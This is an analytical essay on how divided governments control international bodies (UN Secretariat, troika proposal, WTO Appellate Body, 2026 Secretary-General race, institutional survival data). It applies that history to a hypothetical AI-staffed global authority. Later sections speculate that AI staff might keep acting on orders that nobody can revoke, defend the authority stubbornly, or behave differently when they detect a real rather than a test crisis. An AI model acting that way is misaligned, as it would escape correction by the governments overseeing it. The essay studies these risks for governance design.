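The Soviet Union preferred secondment, in which a government lends an official to the UN for a year or two. The commission that prepared the UN's first staff rules had warned that such officials could not be expected to put international interests first, since their careers depended on their governments. Hammarskjöld thought a secretariat could absorb some seconded officials, but that a share above about a third would seriously strain it. In 1962 Moscow proposed short-term contracts for the entire staff. It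 also gave Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, a list of eighty posts it wanted for Soviet citizens and the names of seventy serving officials it wanted promoted, according to *U Thant*, a chapter in a history of the Secretariat.

Colleagues in the UN Secretariat assumed that Soviet officials were Moscow's agents, and reportedly bypassed them or gave them pointless work that kept them away from real information. One Soviet under-secretary openly sent notes of guidance to the Soviet ambassador during Security Council meetings, until Secretary-General U Thant ended his service. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee claimed that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the Secretariat were intelligence officers, though this is a rival's estimate and may be too high.

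The majority of the staff worked around the minority, and the Secretariat carried on with a Western bias rather than stalling, as the sceptic expects a staff divided like this to do. This bias gave the Soviet Union a genuine grievance, which the Congo crisis brought into the open.

### The Congo

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened, and the mining province of Katanga had declared independence. The Congolese government asked the UN for help. On 13 July the Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld to provide military assistance, in consultation with the government, until its own forces could cope. The Soviet Union voted in favour and nobody voted against.

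In September the president, Joseph Kasavubu, and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, each announced that he had dismissed the other. The resolution required Hammarskjöld to consult the government, but there were now two, each backed by different UN members. Andrew Cordier, an American temporarily in charge of the UN mission, closed the airports and the capital's radio station to prevent fighting. The closures hurt Lumumba, whom Moscow supported, far more than Kasavubu.

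The Council had not made clear which government it meant. Hammarskjöld repeatedly asked it for guidance, but he explained at Oxford that the members often could not assemble a majority for any particular answer. Sometimes they knew this before they met and left the problem to him. He also argued that he had no right to stop work just because some members disliked how it was going. The Council could order him to stop, but until it did, the resolution remained in force.

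This default made the Soviet veto nearly useless. In July, Moscow could have blocked the operation by voting no. By September, ending or redirecting the operation required a new resolution, which the Western members could stop. The deadlock left one official free to decide which airports to close.

### Khrushchev's three-person executive

On 23 September 1960, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked the United Nations General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutral states. According to the UN record of the speech, he objected that one official alone interpreted and executed the decisions of the Council and the Assembly. People soon called his proposal the troika, after the Russian sleigh drawn by three horses.

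Khrushchev was also thinking of a larger force, since both sides' disarmament plans at the time would have given the UN its own armed forces under the Security Council's orders. He said that after the Congo it would be hard to agree to create such an army without a guarantee against its misuse. A state that might join a powerful AI authority would face the same problem, because it could veto a new mandate but would still have to trust whoever carried out an existing one.

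The speech did not specify a voting rule, but Western governments understood the plan to give each of the three a veto. That would have extended the veto from the Council's decisions to every step in carrying them out. Suppose a peacekeeping operation requires fifty decisions, and each of the three heads objects to one decision in fifty, independently of the others. Even if all three support the operation overall, the chance that none of them blocks a decision and halts it is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent.

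The operation had continued under a single Secretary-General despite disagreement in the Council, but disagreement among the troika's three members would have left it without orders. Founders who feared a permanent AI authority above all else might want such deadlock, though it would also mean that the authority could rarely finish an inspection.

Khrushchev had told the journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Hammarskjöld replied at Oxford on 30 May 1961. He conceded that all officials have sympathies and ideals, but argued that they can keep these out of their work, as judges must. When a mandate was vague, he looked for guidance in the Charter, in law and in the UN's earlier decisions. He also consulted ambassadors in private and set up advisory committees of governments with opposing views. He admitted that these steps would still leave enough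 discretion to provoke accusations of bias.

The lecture makes a good case that an official can be impartial, but it is much less useful to a government that suspects an official of bias, because it is hard for Moscow to verify that official's integrity.

The Soviet plan would have needed a Charter amendment, and therefore American ratification. It offered the neutral states a third of the executive, but Time's *The Three Horses* (1961) reported that few of them had been won over, because they had seen how the Soviet Union used its vetoes. That year Khrushchev told President Kennedy in Vienna that the idea was "not negotiable", and Soviet diplomats proposed versions of it in talks on Laos and on a nuclear test ban.

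Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in Africa on 18 September 1961. The Soviet Union could now veto any successor, which should have been its best chance to impose its troika plan, but it retreated within two weeks. It proposed a single interim head who would cooperate with three deputies without vetoes, according to *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*, a newspaper report from October. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, rejected this as "no real compromise", according to *East-West Deadlock On U.N. Secretariat Issue*. Time reported that the United States would accept five assistants, provided the Secretary-General did not have to consult them.

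The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, indicated that Moscow would drop the troika in exchange for a non-Western candidate, and Thant, the Burmese ambassador, became Acting Secretary-General in November. This gave the Soviet Union a say in who held the office, but very little control over what he did there. Thant refused to let governments dictate his senior appointments. When France pressed him to take a Frenchman as his chief of staff, Thant replied that France was free to veto him. He named eight "principal advisers" from countries in every camp, but they met only about once a month, and within a year he quietly let the meetings lapse.

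### Which countries hold the senior posts

Governments can also influence a secretariat by getting their own citizens hired. The General Assembly has said that, as a general rule, no country should monopolise a senior post and no official in one should be succeeded by someone of the same nationality. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* finds that several departments have deviated from this rule since 2007. France has held the senior post in peacekeeping, the United States in political affairs, Russia in counter-terrorism and the United Kingdom in humanitarian relief, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024).

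Paul Novosad and Eric Werker researched the nationalities of the roughly eighty most senior Secretariat officials listed in each UN yearbook from 1947 to 2007. They divided each country's share of the posts by its share of world population. By this measure, the most overrepresented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. From 1950 on, Sweden averaged 0.1 per cent of the world's people and 4.3 per cent of the senior posts, including Hammarskjöld's. China averaged about 1 per cent of the posts.

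Novosad and Werker also found that population share alone explained 11 per cent of the variation in countries' shares of the senior posts, while the dues countries owed the UN, which closely follow the size of their economies, explained 70 per cent. The most reliable predictor of a country's gains over time was its investment in diplomacy. An extra percentage point of the world's embassies was associated with an extra 0.6 to 0.7 of a percentage point of the senior posts. This link may not be causal, because a government that decides to care more about the UN might well open embassies and lobby for posts at the same time.

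Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 41 per cent of the senior posts in 1965 and 45 per cent in 2005, even though their share of world population fell from 18 to 13 per cent. A group of states can evidently keep its hold on a secretariat for decades after the conditions that gave it that hold have changed.

However, policy changed even when countries kept their posts. Novosad and Werker estimated how closely the home countries of senior staff agreed with the United States. They scored each country from −1 to 1 by how often it voted with or against the United States in the General Assembly, then averaged the scores, weighted by each country's number of posts. For example, if the United States, which scores 1, held half the posts and a country that scored −0.5 held the rest, the average would be 0.25.

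The actual figure fell below zero around 1980 and mostly stayed there. Americans held over 30 per cent of the posts in the early years, and as their share shrank, citizens of US allies took most of the jobs. When Novosad and Werker held every country's alignment at its 1950 level, nearly all of the decline disappeared, because the allies had kept the seats while their politics moved away from Washington's.

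This is good evidence for the sceptic's third step, because the officials' aims changed while the set of countries they came from stayed fairly constant. The evidence depends on assuming that officials want what their governments vote for, although Article 100 requires them to ignore their governments' positions. By the same measure, the Secretariat also remained closer to the United States than the world's population was.

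Governments care who gets inspection jobs because inspections can be used for spying. In the 1990s a UN commission, UNSCOM, searched Iraq for banned weapons under Swedish and then Australian leadership, with an American as deputy. Several news outlets reported that American intelligence had used it as cover, in one case by hiding devices in its equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. An AI authority's inspectors might see a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or the layout of a military data centre, so rival states would fight hard over who those inspectors were.

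### The search for a Secretary-General in 2026

António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council recommends a successor, whom the General Assembly appoints. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto in the Council, as a resolution does. Members test the candidates in secret straw polls, marking each name "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed", according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The results usually leak within hours.

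Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the first poll on 30 July with ten votes in favour. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana overtook her in August, and Grynspan regained the lead in September. These early polls did not separate the permanent members' votes from the rest, so nobody could tell which negative votes might become vetoes. On 16 October the five permanent members began using red ballots. Goldberg (2026), in *It’s Now a Three-Way Race for UN Secretary-General*, reported that two of them opposed each of the three leading candidates. None of the seven candidates then in the race had the support of all five, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026).

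In November Grynspan reached twelve votes, three more than she needed, according to Al-Monitor's *Costa Rica's Grynspan extends lead in UNSG poll as Nusseibeh places fourth* (2026). The extra votes made no difference because two permanent members again voted against her on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) reports that all eight candidates by then faced a possible veto.

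The Council held its tenth poll on 30 November, with no better result, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The votes for the four leading candidates appear in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026):

| Candidate | Encouraged | Discouraged | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
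| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Nusseibeh, who entered late, had cut her opponents among the permanent members from three to one in ten days, but she was still a vote short of nine. The Council had not reached agreement by 4 December. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that all fifteen members wanted a decision before the end of the year but might have to make contingency plans. Some diplomats expected an under-secretary-general to act as caretaker if the Council missed the deadline. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group had been fairly confident of a deal before Christmas but thought a vacancy was becoming more credible every day.

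The UN Charter does not say what happens if the post of Secretary-General falls vacant. The nearest precedent is from 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie and the United States threatened to veto anyone else. The General Assembly extended Lie's term by three years on its own authority, but it could not make the Soviet Union work with him. The Soviet Union refused to recognise him as Secretary-General, and he announced his resignation in 1952.

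Choosing the candidate the great powers object to least doesn't always produce a weak leader. In 1953 they chose Dag Hammarskjöld as UN Secretary-General expecting a quiet administrator, but he proved more assertive than that. A veto over appointments therefore protects a government only to the extent that it can predict what the person will do in the job.

### How one country emptied a court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how much appointments can matter even when an institution's decisions take effect almost automatically. Under the trade agreement that preceded it, a ruling took effect only if every member, including the losing government, accepted it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule in 1995, so that a ruling stood unless every member, including the winning government, voted to reject it. As with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, the losing side could no longer veto the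 outcome.

Governments could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges on four-year terms. Three of them heard each case. Member governments could override the judges' reading of a treaty with a three-quarters vote, but they preferred to act by consensus and never used this power. The judges' interpretations therefore stood, whether or not most governments liked them.

The United States complained that judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body were inventing obligations it had never accepted. It could not block their rulings, but new appointments needed the consent of every member. In 2016 it refused a second term for the South Korean judge Seung Wha Chang because it objected to his decisions, and from 2017 it blocked all appointments. In December 2019 two of the last three judges finished their terms, which left too few to hear a new case. The final judge left a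 year later. A government that lost a dispute could then keep the ruling from taking effect by lodging an appeal that nobody would hear.

Other members of the World Trade Organization have formally asked more than eighty times to restart appointments to its Appellate Body, and the United States has refused. The European Union, China and several other members set up a voluntary substitute to hear appeals in disputes among themselves.

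This is probably the sceptic's best case. One faction disabled a powerful international court without changing its charter. It could do this because the judges' terms gave the court an unstated expiry date, and renewal required unanimity. A founder who wanted an AI authority to remain removable could copy this arrangement, while one who wanted it to be permanent would let officials stay until their successors arrived.

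### When divided governments lose control of their staff

The Appellate Body's earlier years also support the opposite conclusion. Its judges had unusual freedom for two decades, largely because governments could not agree to correct them. Political scientists who study international organisations as agents, and the states that created them as their principals, have found the same thing elsewhere.

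In 2003, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney applied this approach to the World Bank's reforms and lending from 1980 to 2000. Environmentalists had long objected to the dams and roads the Bank financed. Nielson and Tierney argue that the Bank could act independently while its member governments wanted different things. When enough governments agreed on environmental reform, they brought the Bank under control through the tools that principals normally have, such as choosing staff, monitoring them, adding procedural checks and rewriting the terms of their work.

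*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), which Darren Hawkins edited with Nielson, Tierney and David Lake, develops the theory more generally. States that disagree are less likely to delegate, but once they have delegated, disagreement makes it harder for them to take the power back or issue new orders.

In the earlier example of three blocs at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the unanimity requirement let the licensing department bend the rule without being corrected. If the blocs moved to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the range in which it could do so would shrink by more than two thirds.

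Staff can also shape later institutions. Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* (2014) finds that international officials often help to design new international organisations, and that the ones they help to design tend to be better insulated from government control. These officials draw on their expertise and knowledge of procedure, and they benefit when governments are distracted or divided. On this account, a secretariat can extend its independence to bodies created after its own charter was written.

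When governments disagree, the staff of the international body they oversee sometimes gain more freedom to act. This depends first on whether the staff already have a mandate that continues by default. Hammarskjöld had one in the Congo, but the experts on the Iran sanctions panel needed the Security Council to appoint them and never started work. If a mandate needs frequent renewal, the staff's powers will shrink as governments quarrel.

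The power of factions to obstruct an international body also depends on whether a single government can act alone. The Soviet Union and France could not vote down the Congo operation, so they refused to pay for it. The operation cost 120 million dollars in 1961, while the Secretariat's ordinary budget had recently been under 70 million. Secretary-General U Thant sold bonds to cover the gap, but at the end of his time in office he was still complaining that the UN was essentially bankrupt. The United States similarly blocked the appointment of WTO judges. Governments that cannot agree on new instructions for an institution can often still withhold the money or staff it needs.

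An international body's staff need to want roughly the same thing. The UN Secretariat could use its freedom in the 1960s partly because Hammarskjöld and Thant kept decisions in a small central office. Thant once sent peacekeepers to Yemen and obtained the Security Council's authorisation only afterwards. If his under-secretaries had each taken orders from their own governments, deadlock in the Council would probably have deadlocked the Secretariat too.

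### The same problem with AI staff

AI staff would remove most of the means governments have used to restrain secretariats. An AI system has no career in Moscow to protect, no job that a Senate subcommittee can threaten, and no need for a second term. It would still need electricity, chips and maintenance, so a state that supplied these could cut them off, much as France and the Soviet Union withheld money. An authority that controlled its own data centres and collected licence fees would be less vulnerable to such pressure.

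Replacing an old model would be the closest equivalent to appointing a judge. If each model had a fixed expiry date, any bloc could empty the authority by blocking replacements, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. If models did not expire, the staff would keep acting on old orders that nobody had the votes to change, as in the Congo operation.

Vague mandates would also be more dangerous if AI models staffed the authority. When the Congo had two governments, Hammarskjöld could resign or be persuaded by an ambassador. Thousands of copies of one model might all make the same choice between two governments within a second, and a divided council could not overrule them.

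Unlike Khrushchev, who had no way to test Hammarskjöld beforehand, the blocs could test the system on hundreds of simulated crises like the one in the Congo before agreeing to use it. These tests would reassure them only if the system behaved the same way when it could tell that a crisis was real.

A bloc that did not trust the tests might ask for its own troika of AI systems, each from a different supplier, with all three required to approve each order. If each system rejected one order in a thousand and the authority issued a thousand a day, about three orders would be blocked every day. Letting any two systems overrule the third would keep the work moving. But two of the blocs could then use the authority against the third, which is what Khrushchev accused the West of doing in the Congo.

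## Statistics on how long divided institutions and regimes last

The WTO's Appellate Body collapsed because one government blocked appointments to it, while the UN's Congo operation continued after the governments supporting it had fallen out. Because both sides of the argument can find such cases, survival statistics are a useful check. They include hundreds of institutions that nobody writes histories about. No global AI authority has existed, so the closest substitutes are international organisations, dictatorships and states made up of national units.

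### How international organisations end

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23.

That is more deaths than most scholars had assumed, but the total includes organisations whose work continued elsewhere. In 61 cases a new organisation formally took over, and in another 40 the old one merged with another or was absorbed by it. A further 110 dissolved, expired or went ten years without any activity, which is about a fifth of all the organisations founded. Only four of these expired, including the European Coal and Steel Community, whose founding treaty ran out in 2002. Founders rarely set an end date, so the low number is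 weak evidence of how well expiry dates work.

In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing international organisations ended, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s, as the Cold War order broke up. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers the same two centuries, also finds that outside shocks are a leading factor in why organisations end.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a feature raises or lowers the risk that a surviving organisation will end. European regional organisations had about seven times the risk of global ones. Each extra member state was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower, which compounds to a risk roughly 60 per cent lower for thirty extra members.

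This counts against the sceptic's expectation that a large and mixed membership will pull an institution apart. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that when some members of such an organisation lose interest, others usually still need it. However, she counted each organisation's members when it ended, or in 2015 if it still existed. Failing organisations lose members and successful ones attract them, so some of the apparent protection from a large membership is probably a result of survival.

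An AI authority would be hard to classify in these data. When successions and mergers are not counted as deaths, security organisations had about 1.8 times the risk of death of economic ones, while technical and scientific organisations had about half the risk of economic ones. An authority that wrote testing standards would resemble the technical group, but one that could shut down data centres would be much more like a security organisation.

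### Dead, idle or replaced

Two other studies measured conflict among members directly. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) followed 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. Gray classed an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard model predicts from their wealth, distance and other ties. A "zombie" still met, but its members traded less than predicted, and a dead organisation showed no activity. Overall, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

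In two of Gray's three main models, each additional armed dispute between members in a year was associated with higher odds that an organisation was a zombie rather than alive, by a factor of about 2.6 in one model and 1.5 in the other. There was no clear link in the third model. All three also show a very strong negative association between disputes and death, but probably only because hardly any of the dead organisations had members in an armed dispute. There is slight evidence in the other direction, since in one model organisations whose members voted alike at the UN were less likely to be dead.

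The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade organisation of North African states, is one of Gray's examples. It stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency. A summit in 2001 collapsed after Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. The members did not all meet again until 2012.

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) distinguished between organisations dying and being replaced. They studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014, most of them a random sample from a list of 534. By the end of that period, 36 had died, 16 had given way to a successor, 9 had become part of another organisation and 89 still existed. For the years since 1945, they measured disagreement by how differently members voted in the UN General Assembly. Wider disagreement went with a higher risk of replacement, but neither disagreement nor war between members had a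 detectable link with death.

That result is suggestive at best because the sample has only 16 replacements, but it fits Gray's finding that quarrelling members often leave an organisation idle without abolishing it.

Replacing an organisation gives its members a chance to drop powers they regret, so it is a possible way out of an entrenched authority. Replacement is fairly common. *To reform or to replace?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, 2024) counts some 60 organisations that a legal successor directly replaced in the past century. But the successor may be stronger. When members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade could not settle several disputes within it, they replaced it with the WTO, which had a wider mandate.

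Idle organisations can also become active again. Gray (2026) notes in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that a dormant body can keep its legal authority and its means of coordination at fairly low cost until political conditions change. An AI authority that had done nothing for fifteen years might still have the legal right to forbid a project, and a new coalition of members could start using that right.

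These datasets would also misclassify an AI-run administration that outlasted its council, because they all use meetings or other visible activity to judge whether an institution is still active. If the member states stopped meeting but AI systems went on refusing licences, a researcher who counted meetings might record the authority as dead.

### Staff, voting rules and departures

The best predictor of an international organisation's survival in Debre and Dijkstra's study was a permanent staff of more than 50. In their main model for 1945 to 2014, organisations of that size had about a ninth of the risk of death of smaller ones. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic council. *The Death of Major International Organizations*, a separate study, finds that twenty-one major organisations have died since 1815,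 and that major organisations also died at a much lower rate than minor ones.

The staffing result may be exaggerated. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing figures were for organisations that had ended. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the descriptions they had, so an obscure one that closed with 70 employees could have been put in the wrong group. Governments may also give large staffs to the organisations they already intend to keep.

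Debre and Dijkstra think officials help their organisations survive by brokering compromises, finding new tasks and lobbying for money. In *The Survival of International Organizations*, Dijkstra and von Allwörden (2025) studied six organisations and found that some officials fight hard to save their organisation while others are more cautious. AI staff would have no careers at stake, so they might let the authority close without a struggle, but if their instructions told them to keep it running, they might defend it more stubbornly than any human official.

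Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if the secretariat could act independently and if its headquarters were in a pleasant city, which makes recruitment easier. She measured how pleasant a city was by the hardship pay that American diplomats receive there. The Caribbean Community's secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, once attracted excellent staff but struggled to fill senior posts as conditions in the city worsened. An AI-run administration would not decline in this way.

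Organisations that could decide by majority vote ran a high risk of death in their early years, but after about a decade they were less likely to die than those that required consensus. Twelve of the 60 majority-voting organisations in the sample died, at an average age of about 15. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions may become more stable after a difficult start. If so, an organisation that can still make decisions may last longer than a deadlocked one, at least when members are free to neglect it or leave.

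Debre and Dijkstra detected no link between survival and treaty clauses on withdrawal, amendment and expiry. This does not show that founders can safely leave these clauses out, because most treaties in the sample had withdrawal and amendment clauses, which left little variation to study, and expiry clauses were grouped with amendment procedures.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that international organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members withdraws. However, they tend to survive the exit of a region's dominant state, and many of these states later return, often after reforms. An AI authority might therefore survive a walkout by the United States or China, though it would have little control over AI if the most capable systems were in the country that left.

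The European Commission for the Danube, founded in 1856, was one of the few organisations in these studies that could enforce anything. It had its own ships, police and courts, collected dues from shipping, and could issue binding rules without its members' direct approval. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recounts that it survived the First World War even though its members had fought on opposite sides. The victors then expelled Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey, and the Commission continued until 1939. An authority with its own income can evidently outlast the coalition that founded it, though this one did not survive the next great shift of power in eastern Europe.

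### Removing a leader and ending a regime

Dictatorships are a better guide to what happens when an institution can use force against its opponents. Svolik's finding that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally comes from a count of 303 cases:

| How they lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
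| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These figures leave out dictators who died of natural causes or stepped down under the regime's own rules, so they don't mean that a dictator has a 68 per cent chance of falling to a coup.

Even frequent coups would not be enough to prove the sceptic's case, because the next leader may come from the same group and govern in much the same way. Argentina's military rulers replaced President Roberto Viola, a general, with General Leopoldo Galtieri in 1981. They removed Galtieri the next year, after he lost the Falklands War. The regime survived both removals, which happened within seven months, and lasted until 1983.

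"Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions" (Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, 2014) presents a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 that separates changes of regime from changes of leader. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and whose interests count. By this definition, the regime survived roughly half of all changes of leader. Similarly, the members of an AI authority might dismiss its director-general every three years without weakening the authority.

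How long a regime lasts depends heavily on who controls it. Geddes published the averages in the first column below in 1999, and Frantz gave the later ones in 2018:

| Who controls the regime | Average length, 1999 | Average length, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The military | 9 years | 7 years |
| One leader and a personal following | 15 years | 11 years |
| A ruling party | 23 years | 26 years |

The order is the same in both sets, although they come from different samples and the 1999 figure for parties excludes those that foreign armies kept in power.

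Geddes explained this order by what factions lose if the regime ends. Most officers care more about keeping the army united than about holding office. If a serious split threatens the army, they can return to barracks and continue their careers. Politicians in a ruling party have no similar career to fall back on, so a losing faction usually does better by staying in the party and waiting for its turn than by bringing down the government.

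An AI authority would contain people in both positions. National delegates resemble the officers, because they can go home to governments that will still exist if the authority collapses. Career officials are closer to the party politicians. If the delegates keep control, a serious quarrel might end the authority quite quickly, but if power passes to the career officials, their factions would have strong reason to keep the authority running while they fight over it.

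### How sharing power prolongs it

Boix and Svolik found that individual dictators last longer with councils and legislatures. Beatriz Magaloni made a related argument about whole regimes in "Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule" (2008). A dictator's allies have little reason to believe his promises of future jobs if he can change his mind. If a party controls the route to those jobs, the promise no longer depends on him alone, so ambitious allies have less reason to plot. Magaloni argues that this is why regimes with such parties tend to last longer than military ones.

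Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) is the classic example. The party and its predecessors held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. From the 1930s, each president served a single six-year term and largely chose his successor. A politician whose faction lost could expect another chance in six years if he stayed loyal. The single-term limit stopped any one leader from taking over the party and gave most factions a reason to support a system in which they often lost.

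Policy changed from one president to the next. Lázaro Cárdenas nationalised the oil industry in 1938, while the presidents of the 1980s and early 1990s sold off hundreds of state companies. The party therefore lacked a stable will in the sceptic's sense, yet it kept power for 71 years. This counts directly against step 4 of the argument, that only an institution with a stable will can entrench itself.

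The arrangement did not satisfy everyone, and in 1987 a faction led by Cárdenas's son left the party. He ran for president the next year and lost to the PRI's candidate amid widespread accusations of fraud. In 2000 the PRI lost the presidency to an opposition candidate and handed over power peacefully. The bargain prolonged the party's rule by decades but did not make it permanent.

It is also hard to tell how much of this durability comes from the institutions. Dictators tend to share power when their allies are strong enough to demand it, and a regime with strong, well-organised allies might last a long time even without a party congress. A global authority could copy the PRI's rotation of leaders and still lack the local organisations and patronage that kept the party's supporters loyal.

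### Does succession change much?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* reports two apparently conflicting views of succession. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

Both could be right, since they measure different things. Sandberg's average includes all the dictators who fall long before old age can affect them. Suppose that ending ageing gives nine out of ten dictators no extra time, because their rivals still remove them, and gives the tenth another forty years. The average gain is four years, but people worry about the tenth dictator, who might be another Stalin or Mao.

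A dictator's death rarely ends the regime. "When Dictators Die" (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime remained in place in 92 per cent of cases. But a successor can take the regime in a new direction. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the Communist Party stayed in power each time. It then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms helped bring down the Soviet system within seven years.

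An authority that kept replacing its AI staff with copies of one model might avoid this kind of change in its staff, but governments could still change, and their delegates could vote for different instructions.

### States that broke up along national lines

National blocs have governments and territory of their own, which makes multinational states a useful comparison. In *Where Nation-States Come From* (2007), Philip Roeder argues that nearly all successful independence movements began with what he calls a *segment-state*, a territory inside a larger state with its own officials and a population that the law treats as a distinct people. Of the 177 new nation-states he counted, most of them from the twentieth century, 153 (86 per cent) had been segment-states immediately before independence. Many were colonies, and others were republics within the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

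This is strong evidence about where new states come from but much weaker evidence about how often divided states break up. If 300 segment-states had existed and 153 had become independent, about half would have left. If 1,500 had existed, only about a tenth would have. In either case, 86 per cent of new states could have begun as segment-states.

The end of communism in Europe offers a small comparison that avoids this problem. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia were all federations of national republics, and all three broke up along the republics' borders. Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Albania had no such republics, and none broke up. These five countries were also less ethnically divided, so federal structure cannot fully explain the difference. India and Switzerland have kept powerful regional governments for generations without breaking up.

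Henry Hale's "Divided We Stand" (2004) may explain some of the difference. He found that federations of ethnic regions were much more likely to collapse if one region was far bigger than the rest, as Russia was within the Soviet Union. Such a region can become a rival centre of power, and the smaller ones have reason to fear it. An AI authority would start with a similar imbalance if one member had most of the world's frontier computing power.

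Yugoslavia went furthest in sharing the top job among all its national units. After its long-time ruler Tito died in May 1980, an eight-member presidency took over, with one member from each of the six republics and the two provinces within Serbia. The chair rotated every May in a fixed order. The handovers took place on schedule for ten years, although the economy was in serious trouble and the republics increasingly disagreed about how to fix it.

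Between October 1988 and March 1989, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević brought both provinces and the republic of Montenegro under his influence. With Serbia's vote, his bloc held four of the presidency's eight seats, which was enough to block a decision but one short of the five votes needed to pass one. In March 1991 the army asked the presidency to declare a state of emergency, but the proposal did not get five votes.

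Two months later Croatia's member, Stipe Mesić, was due to take the chair. The handover had always been a formality, but it still required five votes, and Milošević's allies withheld theirs. Yugoslavia had no head of state when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June. European mediators got Mesić into office a few days later, after fighting had begun in Slovenia. In October the four members of the Serbian bloc started meeting without the others and claimed the powers of the full presidency.

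Deadlock did not preserve the federation, because the republics could act on their own. They had governments, police and local defence forces, and Slovenia used its own to take control of its border posts. The federal army was supposed to hold the country together, but it drew conscripts from all the country's peoples, and many Slovenes and Croats deserted. This strongly supports the sceptic's point that someone has to enforce a deadlocked institution's rules. But AI would be most likely to change this part of the story, because an automated army would not depend on conscripts who might desert.

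### What the past cases had in common

Past regimes had rivals beyond their borders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other states destroyed it. Rivals can also weaken a regime without a war. Forethought cites Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. People under a worldwide authority would have no foreign countries to envy, but the authority would still have member states, and a strong one might play much the same role as a foreign rival.

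These regimes also depended on people to use force. Coups removed 205 of Svolik's 303 dictators. An AI army that prevented those coups would have saved fewer than 205 dictators from being overthrown, because leaders who escaped a coup would still have been exposed to other threats, such as a later uprising. The number might be much smaller if ordinary people could still resist an automated army. Nobody can estimate it from these data, because no dictator in the sample had such an army.

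Finally, two centuries is too short to establish that anything is permanent. Suppose researchers followed 40 well-staffed organisations for 50 years each and none of them died. By the usual statistical standard, those 2,000 organisation-years without a death would still be consistent with an annual risk of up to about 0.15 per cent. At that risk, only about 22 per cent of the organisations would survive a thousand years. If the risk were ten times lower, about 86 per cent would. The researchers could not tell from their data which risk was correct, and a single world war could make both estimates useless.

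The passage of time could also make a permanent AI authority more likely. Forethought points out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. With a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, the probability reaches about 63 per cent after a thousand years. An AI authority could fail and its successors could try again many times in that period, and only one would need to succeed. This assumes that an institution can make its rule permanent, which the historical record can neither confirm nor rule out.

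## Controlled experiments with committees and with AI agents

In a laboratory, a researcher can give one member of a committee a veto, keep all the other rules the same, and see what changes, whereas nobody can rerun the history of the Security Council without the veto. However, laboratory committees are small, have only a few dollars at stake, and disband the same afternoon.

### A veto when every decision stands

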